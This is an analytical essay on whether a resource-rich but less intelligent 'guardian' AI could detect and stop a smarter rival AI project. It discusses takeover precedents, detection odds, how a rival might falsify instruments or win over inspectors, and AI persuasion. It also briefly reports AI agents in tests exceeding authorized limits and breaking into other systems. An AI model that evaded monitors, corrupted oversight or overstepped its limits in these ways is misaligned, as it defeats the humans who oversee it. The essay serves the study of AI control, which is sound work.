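In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, beat the program KataGo in 14 of 15 games, although KataGo plays far better than any human. He used a trick that researchers had found by training another program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. Running 90 copies of KataGo wouldn't have helped, because they would all have had the same blind spot. But the program that found the trick was poor at ordinary Go, so a less intelligent guardian may also be able to find a weakness in a smarter rival by trying many things.

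The obvious remedy is to make the copies different, for instance by training them on different data. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually have more varied ways of thinking than human teams, though today's AI teams are much less varied. A capped guardian could vary its copies without making any of them more intelligent. This would take computing power, and each version would need its own safety tests, because one unsafe version could do a lot of damage.

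Some work also has to happen in order. If a tenth of an investigation consists of steps that must wait for earlier ones, such as questioning a witness before checking his story, then adding copies can make it at most ten times faster, and 90 copies would make it about nine times faster. This limit matters when the guardian has only weeks to find and stop a project.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, with teams of agents organized in several ways. It also examines how far the results depend on whether a task divides into parts or consists of steps that depend on one another. Coordination takes a lot of computation. If ten agents work on a task separately and debate it for three rounds, they use the model roughly 30 times as often as one agent working alone.

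The table applies these points to the guardian's main tasks. The ratings are rough judgments, since nobody has measured λ for any of them.

| Task | How well it divides among copies | How much a smarter rival gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watching known sites | Almost perfectly | Little, unless it can falsify the images |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Almost perfectly | Little, unless the work is missing from the record |
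| Comparing sales, electricity and bank records | Well, if the guardian knows what to look for | Some |
| Judging whether a suspect is lying | Badly, because similar copies ask similar questions | A lot |
| Recognizing a new kind of attack | Hardly at all if the copies think alike | Most |

A guardian can't make up for being less intelligent than its rival by using its greater resources to try every possibility. Trammell calculates that light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a library of every possible model with 10 trillion one-bit weights. There are probably also far too many ways to deceive a guardian to list them all.

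In open fighting, a force's strength can grow faster than its numbers. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, discusses Lanchester's laws, a First World War attempt to calculate the outcomes of battles. Under one of these laws, when every unit can aim at any enemy unit, a force's strength is its quality times the square of its numbers. By that law, a force with 90 times as many drones would match one whose drones were 8,100 times as good. The law assumes that both sides can see their targets, so a guardian would have this advantage only after it had found the rival.

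*Can AI quantity beat AI quality* describes an imaginary contest between Alice, who has a few strong AIs, and Bob, who has many weak ones. Bob can attack most of Alice's resources at once, and she can't defend them all because she has to concentrate on a few targets at a time. Alice's results vary more, so she may get a lucky early success that cripples Bob before he can use his full strength. Bob is unlikely to get such luck because he makes so many small attacks that his results stay close to average. A rival that needs only one success would prefer Alice's position, while the guardian could use Bob's method only if it knew where the rival's resources were.

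### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses three cases in which a small force defeated a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 the Aztec capital had fallen. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, although an army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and set out to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo dates his success to 1513, though Afonso failed to take the important port of Aden that year.

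Kokotajlo argues that the Europeans won through better technology and strategy, even though their technological advantage was modest compared with the one people imagine a superintelligence would have. He uses the cases to argue that a takeover doesn't require more power than everyone else has combined. He also says he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that reading more history had not changed his overall view.

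One objection is that the conquistadors had local allies, who by Kokotajlo's own account made up about 98 percent of Cortés's army. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. If the allies did most of the fighting, the conquest was partly a rebellion with foreign leaders. This makes the precedent more worrying for a guardian, because a guardian that forbids powerful AI and inspects everyone's data centers would have many resentful subjects, and a clever rival could offer them help.

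Disease is the other common objection. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor before Pizarro arrived, and his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Afonso, whose opponents had long been exposed to the same illnesses as Europeans. Afonso's case shows that a small force can win without an epidemic, but it is also the least dramatic of the three, because he seized ports and forts with reinforcements from home and did not conquer large empires.

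The choice of cases may exaggerate how often small forces win, because the many expeditions that failed are less famous. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, and only four members of the expedition survived. Even Cortés lost hundreds of men when he fled the Aztec capital in June 1520. But if many rivals tried to overthrow a guardian, even a low success rate would be dangerous.

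The Aztecs and Incas also had weaknesses that a guardian could avoid. Neither knew what the newcomers were, and the Aztec emperor Moctezuma let Cortés into his capital. A guardian would know from the start that someone might try to build a superior AI. It could also cut off its rival's supplies, which neither empire could do. The Spanish kept receiving men, horses and gunpowder by sea, but a rival would receive no more chips if the guardian really controlled the supply. The rival's AI would have to win with the hardware it already had, or first persuade someone to give it more.

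### Lucky once, lucky always

In 1984 the Irish Republican Army tried to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, with a bomb in a Brighton hotel. After she survived, the group declared that it had to be lucky only once, whereas she would have to be lucky always. A guardian has the same problem, because it must stop every dangerous project in every country for as long as it serves, and a single failure could allow someone to build an AI that permanently ends its control.

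The attacker, like the guardian, needs luck. The man who planted the Brighton bomb left a palm print on the hotel's registration card, and police arrested him within a year. A covert AI project has to avoid such mistakes from its first chip purchase until it has an AI that nobody can stop.

If a project must take k risky steps and has a chance e of exposure at each, then

chance of staying hidden = (1 − e)^k

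If a rival's project takes 12 steps, with a 10 percent risk of failure at each, its chance of success is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent. Three independent projects would still have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If the guardian can force a project to take twice as many steps, for instance by requiring licenses for chips, power and cooling equipment, the chance for one project falls to 8 percent. Resource control thus gives the guardian an advantage that doesn't depend on its intelligence, because each extra requirement adds a step where the rival can make a mistake.

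A smarter rival makes fewer mistakes. If it cut the risk of detection at each step to 2 percent, it would have a 78 percent chance of staying hidden through 12 steps and a 62 percent chance through 24. The extra requirements work best against careless rivals and would do little against one clever enough to pass nearly all of them.

But the rival isn't that clever at first. While it is still buying chips and training its AI, a 10 percent risk may be realistic, and the risk drops only once the AI is good enough to plan the rest. The guardian should therefore concentrate on the early steps.

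The guardian also has an advantage because a project must evade every one of its detection methods. If six methods each missed half of all projects, and their errors were independent, only one project in 64 would evade all six. A smart rival would look for something the methods share, such as a database or an inspector.

### Misleading the instruments and the staff

The guardian may not know when a rival has overtaken it. Turchin discusses the same uncertainty from the point of view of a government that wants to take over the world. In 1947, two years before its first atomic test, the Soviet Union claimed that the way to build an atomic bomb was no longer a secret, which left other governments unsure how far it had got. A rival could similarly try to frighten the guardian's allies by falsely claiming to have a superior AI.

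Rivals that really are ahead have reason to hide it. Turchin notes that the British could tell that their codebreaking was better than Germany's, because the Germans never switched to codes that the British machines couldn't break. The guardian could be in the Germans' position. If a rival learned to read its messages or predict its searches, the rival would avoid giving the guardian a reason to change them. Years without an alarm could mean either that nobody was cheating or that someone was cheating undetected.

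A guardian knows only what its instruments and staff report, and an attacker can corrupt those reports. The Stuxnet attack, for example, showed operators normal readings while it broke Iran's centrifuges. More resources help because the guardian can collect many independent kinds of evidence about the same place. Five kinds, such as satellite images, electricity use, deliveries, payments and staff interviews, form 10 pairs that have to agree, and ten kinds form 45. A human forger would probably slip up somewhere, but a smarter AI might be very good at keeping so many details consistent.

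The guardian's overseers could test how reliable its instruments are by running drills, in which they secretly build 100 harmless imitation projects and count how many it finds. If it found 95, they would know that it catches most projects run by people like themselves, but not how well it would do against a smarter rival, because the drills could include only tricks that someone on their own side had thought of.

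The guardian's staff may be easier to mislead than its instruments. A guardian without robots needs inspectors, technicians and guards, and the formula used to estimate the chance of a whistleblower in a covert project also gives the chance of a traitor among them. If 5,000 people work for the guardian and a rival has a 0.1 percent chance of winning over each of them in a year, it will almost certainly win over at least one that year. The guardian can limit the damage by requiring two people to approve anything important. If people worked in 2,500 fixed pairs and made up their minds independently, the chance that the rival would win over both members of any pair would be about 0.25 percent a year. A persuasive AI could raise that chance by giving both people the same good argument, because their decisions would then no longer be independent.

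Nobody knows how persuasive a much smarter AI would be. In the early 2000s, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in a few text conversations and sometimes persuaded the person playing the guard to release it. This is weak evidence, because he kept the transcripts secret and nothing real was at stake, but a much smarter AI might be more persuasive than a human. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents in their tests had exceeded their authorized limits and broken into other organizations' systems.

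The rival might not need to corrupt anyone, because it could openly persuade a government, perhaps truthfully, that the guardian is unfair to it or that its own AI would cure diseases sooner. This is the exception Christiano makes for people who give their resources to an unaligned AI. A guardian that depends on the consent of governments can lose its resources without a security breach, and more chips would do little to prevent this.

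### Rivals that more resources could stop

A guardian's greater resources would probably be enough to stop a project that has not finished its AI. The project still needs chips and time, its members make ordinary mistakes, and copies of the guardian can divide most of the work of finding those mistakes. This applies to most companies, criminal groups and small governments, provided that the guardian's instruments work and somebody acts on its warnings.

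They could also be enough for a while against a finished AI that is only moderately better than the guardian and runs on a few thousand chips at a known location. At λ = 0.4, a 90-fold advantage offsets a sixfold difference in quality, and cutting the power to a building takes little intelligence. The guardian would have to act before the rival copied its AI elsewhere or improved it much.

Some rivals may be smarter only in ways that don't help them hide. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as improving algorithms, without similar progress in other areas. Such an AI would let a rival train better models on fewer chips, but it might be no better than the rival's human staff at lying to inspectors. The guardian's greater resources would still be an advantage, though the rival could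 use its better algorithms to build an AI with broader abilities.

Extra resources help much less against a state with nuclear weapons, because the guardian may find the state's AI project and still be unable to stop it. An AI that keeps improving on the chips it already has will eventually outgrow any fixed advantage in numbers. Resources would help least against an AI that nobody recognizes as a rival, such as one that governments have approved and that has persuaded them to trust it more than the guardian.
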